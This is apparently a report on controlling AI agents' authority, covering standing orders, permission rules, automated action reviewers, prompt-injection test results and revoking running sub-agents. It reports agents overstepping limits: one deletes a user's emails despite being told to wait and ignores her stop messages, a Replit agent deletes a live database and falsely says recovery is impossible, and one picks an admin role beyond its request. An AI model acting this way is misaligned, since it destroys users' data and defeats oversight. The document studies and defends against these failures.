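The agent also writes the report and the log that the owner is supposed to review, so this audit has the same weakness as the one in Aurora. OpenClaw's scheduler keeps a separate history of its runs, which at least shows the owner when each job ran and whether it failed.

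### Which limits the software enforces

The sample order for a weekly status report authorizes the agent to collect figures, write a report and deliver it. The table groups the order's limits by what keeps the agent within them. The last column contains suggestions for how an owner could enforce each limit with ordinary software.

| Limit in the order | What holds the agent to it | A stronger way to enforce it |
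|---|---|---|
| Run every Friday at 4 p.m. | The scheduler | Already enforced |
| Do not send the report outside the organization | The model's compliance | Remove every tool that can send messages, and let the scheduler deliver the report to one fixed channel |
| Do not change the source data | The model's compliance | Give the agent a login that can read the data but not edit it |
| Escalate figures more than two standard deviations from normal | The model's compliance | Have a script calculate the difference and alert the owner |
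| Deliver the report even if the results look bad | The model's compliance | Have a script alert the owner if no report appears |
| Record each completed report in a log | The model's compliance | Use the scheduler's own run history |

The scheduler enforces only the timing, and only partly. It makes the Friday run happen but doesn't prevent the agent from sending another report on Wednesday. The order also contains a conflict that software couldn't resolve. If sales fall by three standard deviations, the escalation rule requires the agent to stop and ask, while another line forbids it to skip delivery because the figures look bad. A person or a capable model would probably send the report with a warning, but the owner should have specified what to do in this case.

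An approval gate written into a standing order is an instruction to the model, which an owner could easily mistake for a working control. OpenClaw warns that the tools section of AGENTS.md is guidance and does not control which tools exist. The real controls are in the settings, where owners can remove tools or require approval for commands. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, the agent can by default run any command on the owner's own machine without an approval prompt. Unless the owner changes that default, a line such as "ask before deleting" works only if the model follows it.

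### The deleted emails

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, lost control of an OpenClaw agent that was working on her email. She described the incident in posts on X, which Willison (2026) reproduced along with a description of her screenshot.

Yue had asked the agent to check her inbox and "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to." She had authorized it to read and recommend, but its access to the account also let it move messages to the trash. As far as her posts show, she gave the instruction in the chat, not in a standing order.

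The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue's real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary so that the model can continue. She concluded that the summary had left out her instruction to wait.

The agent then began deleting emails. Its commands included a comment about a "nuclear option" that would "trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15" except messages on a list to keep. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked what was going on. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", then "Stop don't do anything", then "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands, one of them with a note to keep looping until everything old was gone. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini hosting it and killed its processes.

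Accounts differ on how much the agent deleted. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that it deleted hundreds of emails. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that it "attempted" to delete them. According to Fortune (2026), Kate Crawford of the University of Southern California said at the Mobile World Congress in March that it had deleted Yue's "entire inbox". Windows Central's account is the most plausible, because Yue described watching the deletions happen and the commands excluded recent messages.

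### Why the agent started, and why it kept going

Compaction is a good explanation for why the agent started deleting, but it is Yue's own diagnosis. When someone suggested that other instructions had encouraged the agent to be proactive, she replied that she had removed every such line she could find beforehand, but added, "Maybe I missed something". If one remained, the model may still have had an instruction to take the initiative after losing the one to wait.

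The agent probably continued after three new messages telling it to stop because the software didn't recognize them as commands. Lost text can't explain it, since the messages were new. A code change made around that time, OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, shows that until then a run halted only if the user sent "/stop" or a message consisting entirely of one of six words (stop, esc, abort, wait, exit or interrupt). If Yue had a version from before the change, the software would have treated "STOP OPENCLAW" as conversation and left the response to the model, though "stop" alone would probably have worked.

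The model may also have received her messages too late. Under the current default, a message sent during a run reaches the model only at its next turn, after any running command has finished. If the February version worked the same way, a command that looped through hundreds of emails could have finished before the model read her objection.

OpenClaw's (2026) notes for version 2026.2.24, published just after the incident, list "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" as new stop commands. The code change also adds "stop don't do anything". The notes don't mention Yue, but her three messages match the new phrases exactly, so her case very probably prompted the fix.

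The repair was quick and useful, but the software still relies on a list of phrases. The current list, given in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, would not match "stop deleting my email" and no longer includes "wait". An owner in a panic shouldn't have to remember the right wording, and a stop button that works from a phone would be safer.

### A rule in the text and a rule outside it

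Yue's instruction would have been more durable in AGENTS.md than in the chat. OpenClaw puts that file in the system prompt, separate from the conversation that compaction summarizes. After compaction, it also repeats an excerpt of the file, currently up to 1,800 characters. OpenClaw's *feat(compaction): make post-compaction context sections configurable* lets owners choose which sections to repeat. The defaults are "Session Startup" and "Red Lines", so a rule as important as "never delete without asking" belongs under one of those headings.

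But even a rule that stays in the prompt can fail, because the model may misread it or give more weight to something else. The agent can also edit files, possibly including the one with its orders. Windows Central reports that when Yue confronted the agent, it admitted violating her instruction, apologized and said it had saved a "hard rule" to get approval first. That rule was more text for the model to read, much like her original instruction.

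Yue's rule would have been simple to enforce. Gmail lets an account holder give an application permission to read messages but not change them. With read-only access, the agent's attempts to delete messages would have failed even if it had lost her instruction. Once she had agreed to the list, Yue would have had to delete the messages herself or grant wider access, a small inconvenience for an inbox she cared about.

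She could also have required approval for any command that changed her mail. OpenClaw refuses such a command by default if it can't reach anyone to approve it, whereas an agent that loses a written instruction may carry on as if it had permission.

However, software can't enforce everything in a useful standing order. It can block the delete command, but a rule such as "keep anything a reasonable person might need later" would be hard to enforce in code. An owner should use software to enforce limits when breaking them would cause serious or permanent harm, and use written instructions for the judgments within those limits.

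### Changes since the feature appeared

OpenClaw's guide to standing orders has changed little since April. *Standing orders* (2026), a copy from that month, has the same four parts but also says that the agent "fills idle time productively", a line the current guide omits. The omission is an improvement, because an agent looking for something to do is likely to test the limits of its scope.

The software around the orders has changed more. Each new job that can use tools now stores an explicit list of the ones it may use. If an agent creates a job, that job can have only the tools the agent had at the time, and the agent can't widen the list later. This prevents an agent from using a scheduled job to get more authority than its owner gave it. Jobs that owners create still get every tool unless the owner specifies fewer.

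A newer feature moves part of the order out of the text and into software. OpenClaw's *Standing intents* describes instructions that wait for an event, such as "when someone mentions the launch checklist, remind me to confirm the rollback owner". The software stores each intent in a database and checks for the trigger words without calling the model. By default, an intent expires after 90 days, can fire at most three times and must wait 24 hours between firings. Once the owner cancels an intent, it can't fire again.

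Standing orders lack these limits, which don't depend on the model's memory. But the limits control only when the reminder appears, and the model then decides how to act on it.

OpenClaw cites two studies to justify this design. TriggerBench found that models become worse at remembering to act on a trigger as the conversation grows, and that some end up giving the reminder every time. ProEvent found that proactive agents often do too much and have trouble with cancelled events. Both findings are consistent with what happened to Yue. But as OpenClaw summarizes them, they concern when an agent should act, and an agent that forgets a reminder might still obey a prohibition. A closer test would give an agent a written prohibition at the start of a task lasting several hours, force several compactions, and compare how often the agent violated it when it was placed in the chat, in AGENTS.md, or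 in the software's settings.

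## Permission rules in AI coding agents

Coding agents already come with the kind of software control that would have protected Yue's inbox. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex write and test programs on a person's own computer by running shell commands, which are typed instructions that can start a program, copy files or delete them. A language model proposes each command, and ordinary software around the model runs it, refuses it or asks the user. Anthropic explains that written instructions shape what Claude tries to do but don't change what Claude Code allows.

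Both products have three ways to decide whether to allow a command. A person can approve it, a written rule can allow or deny every command that fits a pattern, or a second AI model can judge it against a policy. The first is per-action approval, while the rule and the second model both authorize commands by class.

### Approving each command

In Manual mode, Claude Code stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or use the network, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. The user sees the exact command and can approve it once, approve it from now on, or refuse it. Sessions normally started in this mode until August 2026, when Anthropic began making automatic review the default.

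Codex asks less often because it works in a sandbox, a restricted area that the operating system enforces. By default, it can edit files and run commands in its working folder without asking, but it can't reach the internet. It must ask before going beyond those limits, as OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains. OpenAI's *权限*, a Chinese-language guide to permissions, recommends this arrangement for most tasks.

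Approval prompts protect people only if people read them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. These rates don't prove that users were careless, since most of the commands were probably harmless. Users do reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, but a plan is easier to reject because a user can dislike an approach that poses no danger.

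An experiment provides better evidence of approval fatigue. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers had none of their own data at risk in the test environment, so developers guarding their own data might reject dangerous commands more often. Testers who got through 50 prompts may also have clicked faster from the start. Even so, if about 86% of people approve a command that is clearly dangerous, per-action approval cannot be the main safeguard. Physicians who review hundreds of an agent's prescriptions could develop the same habit.

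### How supervision changes with experience

The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reposts Anthropic's study of how people supervise Claude Code as they become familiar with it. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people with 750 or more sessions, the share is over 40%, according to gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026).

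Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, stopping it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. The two trends are consistent with each other, because users who have turned off approval prompts have to watch the work and step in, while those who approve every step can correct the agent at the next prompt.

The higher interruption rate is mildly reassuring because it suggests that experienced users have not stopped paying attention, but it doesn't show that they interrupt at the right moments. An interruption may correct a dangerous command or just add a detail the user forgot. Claude Code asked about every action by default, so some users may only have been changing a setting they never liked, which would explain part of the difference the study found. People who disliked working with the agent may also have quit long before their 750th session.

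Watching an agent and interrupting it works best when mistakes unfold slowly or can be undone. A person can stop an agent that is taking a poor approach to a long piece of code, but a command that deletes a database may finish before anyone reads it.

### A rule that allows a test command

Suppose a developer is tired of approving `npm test`, which runs a project's automated tests, and chooses not to be asked again. Claude Code saves the rule `npm test *`, which applies to later sessions in the same project. The developer probably has in mind only the harmless act of running the tests and listing the failures.

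The asterisk stands for any text, so the rule also covers any options the agent adds. Some testing tools have an option that overwrites the stored correct answers with the program's current output. If the agent used it, every failing comparison would pass, but the bugs would still be there. The developer could prevent this by writing `npm test` with no asterisk, which matches only that exact command.

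Even a rule that permits only the exact command `npm test` doesn't determine what the command will do, because `npm test` runs whatever script the project currently lists under that name. Suppose a colleague adds a step that empties a database before each test. This is routine on a practice database, but if the project's settings happen to point to the live database, the agent will erase customers' records while obeying the same rule as before.

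Pharmacists whose authority depended on a federal committee's recommendations had a similar problem in 2025. The developer could reduce the risk by giving the tests a login that works only on the practice database, so a mistaken setting would produce an error instead of a deletion.

The wording has a larger effect in Codex. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, an "allow" rule lets a matching command run outside the sandbox without a prompt. A developer who allowed `npm test` just to avoid approving it each time would also give the tests access to the internet and to files that the sandbox had protected. If the tests already run properly inside the sandbox, the developer doesn't need the rule.

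Claude Code and Codex both limit the damage a careless rule can do. If an agent joins a second command to `npm test`, Claude Code checks the two separately, and Codex does the same for simple combinations. When rules conflict, both products apply the stricter one. A company can therefore forbid a group of commands, and an employee's narrower rule can't allow any of them.

Codex also lets whoever writes a rule attach examples of commands that should and should not match, and it checks the rule against them when it loads. Medical standing orders could usefully include sample patients for the same purpose. But the examples test only which commands the rule covers, so they would not reveal that the test script empties a database.

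OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) recommends precise rules, such as one for `cargo test`, over broad ones such as `python`. A rule that allows every `python` command lets the agent run almost any code it can write. Even so, *Auto-review* found that a "sizable minority" of Codex users inside OpenAI had such a rule. Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing shell commands as of June 2026. It also reports that 5% allow every shell command and another 43% have rules for Python or similar programs, though it is unclear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules.

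These rules are partly a product of approval fatigue. A developer who has approved 40 Python commands in a day will want to stop being asked, and the broadest rule stops the most prompts.

### Automated reviewers

An automated reviewer is meant to reduce permission prompts while still limiting what the agent can do. Claude Code's auto mode first applies the user's rules, then allows most reading and most edits in the working folder. It sends nearly everything else to a classifier, a second AI model that decides whether to allow or block the action. The classifier also reviews work that the agent passes to a sub-agent. Auto mode sets aside very broad rules, such as those allowing all Python commands, but keeps narrow ones, such as a rule allowing `npm test`. Anyone who writes that narrow rule therefore still needs to know what the test script does.

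The default policy blocks more than 20 kinds of action, including mass deletion of cloud data, changes to live systems, new access permissions, and sending sensitive data to outsiders. It has exceptions, such as installing software that the project already lists as a requirement.

The classifier must also determine what the user has authorized. Anthropic tells it to treat anything the agent chooses by itself as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. In one incident from the company's internal log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The policy would block this because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

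Approval given in conversation is also narrow. If the classifier blocks a force push, a command that overwrites a project's shared history, the user can't clear it by writing "you can force-push". The message must name the branch, and it covers one action unless the user makes clear that the permission is standing. Auto mode therefore has both arrangements found in medicine, a written policy for the class and a specific order for the exceptional case.

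Claude Code's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. The explanations could lead the classifier to approve a dangerous step, and the results could include a web page with text meant to mislead it. But without them, the classifier can't determine whether an agent trying to cancel job 123, for example, looked up the right job or made up the number.

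Codex's reviewer gets more context, in the form of a shortened transcript that includes the agent's visible messages and tool results, and it can look up missing facts. This should help it understand unusual requests, but it also exposes it to misleading text. When Anthropic tested a fuller transcript with its own classifier, the classifier performed worse on unauthorized actions.

Codex sends only a few actions to its reviewer because the rest run inside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with a snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720. After the seven denials, the agent found a safer method four times and stopped to ask the user three times. With manual approval, all 720 actions would have interrupted someone.

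### Published error rates

Anthropic measured how often the classifier that reviews actions in an early version of auto mode blocked harmless actions and missed harmful ones. The classifier first runs a quick filter that errs toward blocking, then a slower review of whatever the filter flags.

| What Anthropic tested | Sample | Error | Quick filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions from employees' sessions | 10,000 | Wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
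| Real actions that went beyond what the user authorized | 52 | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send data to outsiders | 1,000 | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% figure matters most because it comes from agents that overstepped while trying to help. It is also the least certain, because it represents about nine misses in 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample contains only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged later, so it leaves out any harm nobody noticed. Anthropic has since changed the default classifier model from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5, so current rates may differ.

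In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. In one case, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of changes to a project), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force push. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a miss rate of 81% in a test of 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios. Ordinary requests are usually clearer, but the result supports the view that vague instructions are the main weakness.

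In the study with paid testers, auto mode blocked far more dangerous commands than the testers did. It blocked 937 of the 1,053, or 89%, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers caught only six of the 116 it allowed, so asking them to double-check its decisions would have added almost nothing.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode and may have based the choice on the task. Another limitation is that an AI model graded the harm.

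Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer for Codex caught 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped. It also caught 99.3% of artificial cases of prompt injection, in which text in a file or web page is meant to take control of the agent. They don't give the number of cases, and their tests differ from Anthropic's, so these figures can't be used to rank the two products.

In July 2026, Trajectory Labs, an outside company commissioned by Anthropic, tested Claude models and GPT-5.6 Sol with and without automatic review. It ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against the same models without a reviewer, so the reviewer had few attacks left to stop. For GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the success rate was 19.03% with full access and 5.83% with automatic review. The reviewer may not account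 for the whole drop, because automatic review also keeps the sandbox, which full access removes. OpenAI released a newer version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results.

### What each mistake costs

When the classifier wrongly blocks an action, the agent receives the refusal and looks for a safer way to do the job, which usually takes one more attempt. If auto mode blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, it goes back to asking the user. Wrong blocks do more harm indirectly, because people who find a reviewer annoying may turn it off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions already start in a mode that skips nearly all permission checks.

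The harm from a missed action can be negligible or severe. A user may never notice that an agent overwrote a temporary file, but if the agent publishes a password or deletes the only copy of a database, catching the action later won't undo it.

A reviewer's average cost per action depends on both kinds of mistake:

$$p\,m\,C_m + (1-p)\,f\,C_f$$

Here $p$ is the share of actions that are harmful, $m$ is the share of harmful actions that the reviewer misses, and $C_m$ is the cost of each miss. $f$ is the share of harmless actions that the reviewer blocks, and $C_f$ is the cost of each such block.

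Suppose that 10 of an agent's 10,000 actions are harmful. (Nobody has published the real number.) At Anthropic's error rates, the quick filter alone would miss 0.7 harmful actions on average and wrongly block about 850 harmless ones. With both stages, auto mode would miss 1.7 and wrongly block 40. The second stage would therefore prevent about 810 wrong blocks but let through one more harmful action.

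That trade is worthwhile if a wrong block wastes a minute and a typical miss takes less than about 13 hours to repair, but not for actions that could destroy a company's records. A company could use both stages for ordinary work and the stricter filter for anything that touches live data, with a person deciding the cases that filter blocks. The person would have far fewer cases to review, and so a better chance of reading each one.

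In the same example, auto mode would block about 48 actions, only eight of them harmful. A user who keeps finding that blocks are mistaken might start overriding them without reading them, which would bring back approval fatigue.

Anthropic acknowledges that someone who actually reviews every command may be worse off with auto mode's classifier, and it recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems. Trębacz and colleagues likewise warn that Codex's reviewer does not guarantee security.

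### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the startup community SaaStr, was building an app with an AI agent from Replit, which also hosts its customers' apps. Lemkin wrote on X that he had declared a code freeze and repeatedly told the agent not to change anything without permission. The agent still deleted the app's live database, which contained records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

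The agent then told Lemkin that restoring the data was impossible. This was wrong, and Lemkin recovered the records. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on them.

The freeze was only a written instruction, like the one Yue gave her email agent. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. The company also began work on a mode in which the agent could plan without changing code.

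Separating the databases was the better remedy for this failure. Developers often need to delete and rebuild a practice database, so a rule against every such command would interfere with their work, and a reviewer would have to judge each time whether the user had consented. With separate databases, the agent can keep permission to run the whole class of commands because none of them can reach customers' records.

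### A cloud role with too much power

Anthropic reported a different kind of mismatch in August 2026. An employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information in a cloud computing account. Claude chose a role, or bundle of permissions, that gave full administrative control over the account. Auto mode blocked the role before it took effect because it didn't match the request.

Anthropic's account is brief and comes from an article promoting auto mode, but the mistake is easy to understand. An administrator can read bills, so assigning that role would have completed the task. A check that covered only whether the new user could see the billing page would have passed.

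*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes an agent's tools, which determine what it can do, from its authorization, which determines what it is allowed to do. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to credentials such as passwords and access tokens. An agent may hold a valid credential and still lack the user's authority for a particular action. The cloud provider usually can't detect this, because it checks the credential but never sees the user's request.

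The classifier checked that request, which is an advantage over a fixed rule. But it misses some cases, and an administrator's role is too powerful to depend on one judgment. The company could give the agent a login that can assign only roles on a short approved list, much as a formulary limits a pharmacist to certain drugs. A request for the administrator's role would then fail even if the classifier approved it.

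## Withdrawing authority from an agent that is already running

Suppose a company authorizes an AI agent to organize a conference. By 2 p.m., the agent has handed 300 invitations to an email service, which will send them at 3 p.m. It has also reserved 50 hotel rooms, and the reservation will become a paid booking at 5 p.m. unless someone cancels it. The agent has started two sub-agents, one to order catering and one to book travel, and given each a token, a digital credential that other services accept in place of a password. Then the events manager calls off the conference, revokes the agent's permission and shuts the agent down.

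Much of the work can continue without the agent.

| What is left | Why it can continue | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 300 queued invitations | The email service accepted the job earlier and does not check the agent's permission again before sending | A second check at the moment of sending, or someone deleting the job |
| Catering sub-agent | It is a separate program with its own token, which may still work after the main agent's token stops working | A shutdown signal and revocation of the sub-agent's own token |
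| Travel sub-agent | The same reasons, and the sales department also uses it | Ending its conference work without ending its work for sales |
| Hotel reservation | The hotel will complete the booking without asking the company again | A cancellation that the hotel accepts before 5 p.m. |

Summer Yue stopped her email agent by killing its processes, but here the remaining work is on other computers, so killing the agent's own processes would not stop it. Exercising a right to terminate at any time, like the one in Utah's agreement with Doctronic, ends an agent's legal authority, but software still has to enforce the change.

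### Why a stop command may not stop the work

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets agents from different vendors exchange tasks, both treat cancellation as a request. According to *Airlock* (2026), software that receives an MCP cancellation "is not obligated to actually stop the work", and an A2A agent tries to cancel with no guarantee of success. This is realistic, because a task may be impossible to stop by the time the request arrives. But an operator who sees "cancelled" should not assume that nothing more will happen.

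In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six open-source frameworks for building agents, including LangGraph, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK. In all six, an action could take effect after the framework had reported the run cancelled. In the five Python frameworks, this happened when a tool ran on a worker thread, a separate line of execution that the cancellation did not reach.

Refusing permission can fail in a similar way. Five of the frameworks can pause for a person's approval, but the pause stops only the branch of work that requested it. If the model proposes two actions at once, the second may go ahead while the person is still considering the first. This happened in 215 of 1,200 runs when Khan ran live models through unmodified frameworks. Those tasks gave the models an opportunity to combine actions. On more natural customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time,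 so the problem is probably rarer in ordinary use.

Khan also built SoundGate, a program outside the framework, to prevent these failures. Every action must pass through SoundGate, which blocked all the failures in the tests. On simulated retail tasks, it refused no legitimate changes and added about a millisecond to each. SoundGate can block only what agents send through it, so it could not recall invitations that the email service had already accepted.

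### What counts as a completed revocation

*Delegation Rights* (2026), a legal analysis, argues that besides ending future access, revocation should invalidate active credentials, stop pending automated work and, where applicable, trigger duties to delete data. A company then needs a way to know that the pending work has stopped.

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes a test, root-scoped quiescence, for whether revocation is complete. The "root" is the original grant from which an agent and its sub-agents received their authority. The test is met when that grant can no longer cause any new protected action and the company has accounted for every action that got through before the services began blocking.

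The definition depends on a fence, a block that each service installs against the withdrawn grant. Let $b_p$ be the moment when service $p$ installs its fence, and let $k$ be an action that $p$ accepted under the grant and that was still open at the withdrawal or came after it. For every such action,

$$k \prec_p b_p,$$

where $\prec_p$ means "earlier in $p$'s own log". The service must also issue a receipt for each of these actions. Using each service's own log avoids having to compare the hotel's clock with the company's. Finally, every queued job, token and sub-agent that relied on the grant must have finished, lost its power to act or moved to another valid grant.

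In the conference example, the method would work as follows:

1. A central ledger retires the conference grant and advances its version number. Nobody can issue new tokens or start new sub-agents under the old version. The ledger also fixes the list of services and communication channels to check.
2. The system traces which jobs, tokens and sub-agents were actually using the grant. The travel sub-agent can continue its work for sales. It can continue a conference booking only if another current grant independently covers that same booking. If the booking needed permission from both events and finance, losing either one stops it.
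3. The email service, the hotel and every other service on the list install their fences.
4. The system matches each message that left one service with its arrival, rejection or expiry at another. Without this step, two services could both correctly report empty queues while a catering order was traveling between them.
5. Each service returns a signed report of its fence, its remaining work and the actions it accepted earlier.
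6. A verifier combines the reports and returns one of three results: quiescent, not quiescent or indeterminate. It returns "indeterminate" if a report is missing or contradictory, and waiting longer never turns that into a success.

### Tests and limits of the method

Zhu and Wang built a working ledger and a local service and ran 17 test cases. In the most useful comparison, a separate process had already scheduled an action when they tried to stop it. The action still went through in both cases where they only cancelled the task, and in the one case where they retired the grant without installing a fence. When they retired the grant and installed a fence, the service rejected the action in both cases. The fence also worked after a restart and against a process that had opened the ledger before the withdrawal.

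All 17 cases ended as the researchers had specified in advance. A separately written checker agreed with every result and rejected all 44 records the researchers had deliberately falsified.

These tests are good evidence that the software follows its design, but the actions tested were only harmless entries on one computer. No real email service, bank or cloud provider took part, so the tests don't establish whether providers would install fences or how long they would take. A hotel that accepts cancellations only by telephone might leave the verdict indeterminate. A company should therefore find out which services can block and report on pending work before it lets an agent use them for anything costly.

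A completed revocation does not undo actions taken before the fences were installed. If the company retires the grant at 2:58 and the email service installs its fence at 3:01, some invitations will already have gone out. The system can still certify the revocation as long as it has receipts for them. Revocation also cannot erase information that a caterer has read. Sending apologies or canceling a booking is a new task that needs its own authority. A manager who revokes everything at once might remove the agent's ability to cancel the hotel rooms, so it would be better to start by withdrawing the power to book and pay.

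Some outcomes may remain unknown after a company revokes an agent's permission. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a purchase request receives no reply. Revoking permission blocks another attempt, but the first purchase may have succeeded. The company should count the item against the agent's limit until the seller confirms what happened.

### Passing narrower authority down a chain

Revocation is easier if each sub-agent has little authority to begin with. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends narrowing authority each time it is delegated. If the conference agent may spend $20,000, it might let the catering sub-agent spend $5,000 with one supplier until Friday. The sub-agent could then let a helper compare menus but not hire a second caterer.

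Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, explain why ordinary access tokens are poorly suited to withdrawing authority from a running agent. A standard token's contents stay fixed once a service issues it, and a chain of sub-agents may need several tokens nested inside one another. Their system keeps the delegations in a graph and checks it whenever an agent asks to act. Each link can carry a condition, such as an expiry time or a requirement to use secure hardware. They proved several properties of the system and measured its speed on large artificial permission graphs. These results are useful engineering evidence but provide little evidence of how agents behave under the system.

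Sub-agents can together exceed the original agent's authority even when each stays within its own narrower limits. In another example from Zhou and Zhang, an agent with permission to buy one item delegates the purchase to two sub-agents, each with permission to buy one. Both buy one, so the company gets two items. The remedy is a shared record in which a sub-agent reserves the purchase before making it. Checking the remaining quantity and reserving it must happen as one indivisible step, or both sub-agents could claim the last item.

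A sub-agent might also get around its limits by asking a more powerful agent to act for it. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend rechecking authority at every privileged action, including after handoffs and delays. The catering sub-agent's request to the main agent should not count as permission from the events manager.

Withdrawing one link in a chain raises the problem of shared agents. If events and sales both authorized the travel sub-agent, shutting down everything below the conference agent would disrupt sales. Following only the company's own records could have the opposite fault and miss a sub-agent at an outside travel agency. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define the agents that should lose authority as

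$$T(e,G)=\operatorname{reach}(G)\setminus\operatorname{reach}(G\setminus\{e\}).$$

Here $G$ is the network of delegations, $e$ is the withdrawn link, and $\operatorname{reach}(G)$ is the set of agents with a valid path back to an original grant. An agent loses authority only if all of its valid paths used the withdrawn link.

This calculation can fail when events and sales withdraw permission at the same moment. If the software handles each withdrawal separately, it finds that the other department still authorizes the travel sub-agent, so it revokes nothing. The software has to remove both links before checking.

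Liu and colleagues tested their software on 500 recorded runs of LangGraph workflows. It identified the right agents every time and preserved 320 instances of a shared agent that a simple cascade would have cut off. But the formula works only if any one authorization is enough, so it does not fit an agent that needs two approvals. The software also relies on other systems to deliver the revocation to each agent, which may be the harder task when the agents belong to different companies.

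### Sub-agents that outlive the agent that started them

If someone terminates a supervising agent, its sub-agents may keep running unsupervised. Reid and colleagues recommend that the supervisor pass the shutdown signal to all its sub-agents. This works for an orderly shutdown, but a supervisor that crashes may never send the signal, so they also recommend limiting how long each sub-agent can run and capping the number of sub-agents, their calls and their resource use.

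Another approach makes a sub-agent's authority depend on its parent. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes an existing scheme in which a sub-agent's credentials lapse unless the parent regularly proves that it is still running. If credentials last two minutes without renewal and the parent crashes, the sub-agent can act for about two more minutes, provided that services check its credentials on every request. A shorter period would reduce the risk, but a brief network failure could then stop healthy sub-agents mid-task.

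*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) sets out a broader procedure. The control software marks every descendant invalid, stops new work, reports any agents it cannot reach, and records what they did before the revocation and what they might still do. If this takes longer than a declared limit, a person takes over. The paper presents a system design without test results, but the time limit is a good idea because it gives someone a definite time to start calling suppliers.

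### Withdrawing only part of the authority

Full revocation is often more than the situation requires. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes withdrawing only part of an AI agent's authority, much like the Texas Medical Board's limits on Michael Gallagher, and gives a trading agent as an example.

In one example, there is evidence that untrusted text has begun to influence a trading agent's decisions. The agent may continue to analyze the market and offer advice, but a person must approve the affected orders, so a bad recommendation no longer becomes a trade automatically.

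An agent can also lose some authority when it has done nothing wrong. Suppose evaluators tested a trading agent in calm markets, and prices then begin to swing violently. The test results no longer apply to current conditions, so the system might lower the agent's trading limits, require approval for each order or restrict it to recommendations. It can restore the authority later if the evidence supports it, up to a ceiling set by the delegator.

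Orders that have been approved but are still in a queue need separate treatment. The system numbers each version of the agent's authority and attaches the current number to every order it approves. In Shajari's example, an order approved under version 41 is still in the queue when new evidence leads to a lower trading limit, which creates version 42. The gateway rejects the old approval, and the order needs a complete new authorization.

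Suppose the limit was $10,000 and the waiting order is for $8,000. If the new limit is $5,000, the order will fail the second check. If the new limit is $9,000, the order is still small enough, but the gateway holds it until the system approves it again. This causes some unnecessary delays because the prototype uses one version number for all of an agent's authority. A change to the agent's right to borrow would delay the same order even if the trade required no borrowing.

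Shajari tested the prototype with a simulated broker. The prototype reduced and restored authority as the evidence changed, left authority unchanged when new evidence was irrelevant, and stopped outdated orders before they reached the broker. The tests did not cover a real broker, where an order might already be on its way when the limit falls. The method also depends on the system detecting that conditions have changed.

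Agents can help by checking whether they still have permission. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026), when authority changed without any signal, a GPT model completed 25 of 36 tasks that it no longer had permission to finish. When it had a simple tool for checking its status, it completed two. Those two cases are a reason to keep the gateway.

A user may also change only part of an instruction. *Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces software that tracks which permissions depend on which parts of the instruction. If the events manager had moved the conference to another hotel, such software could cancel the permission to book the old rooms and keep the permission to book flights. In tests with three language models on two tasks, the software made the agents' actions safer and raised their completion rate.

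### When the agent itself has changed

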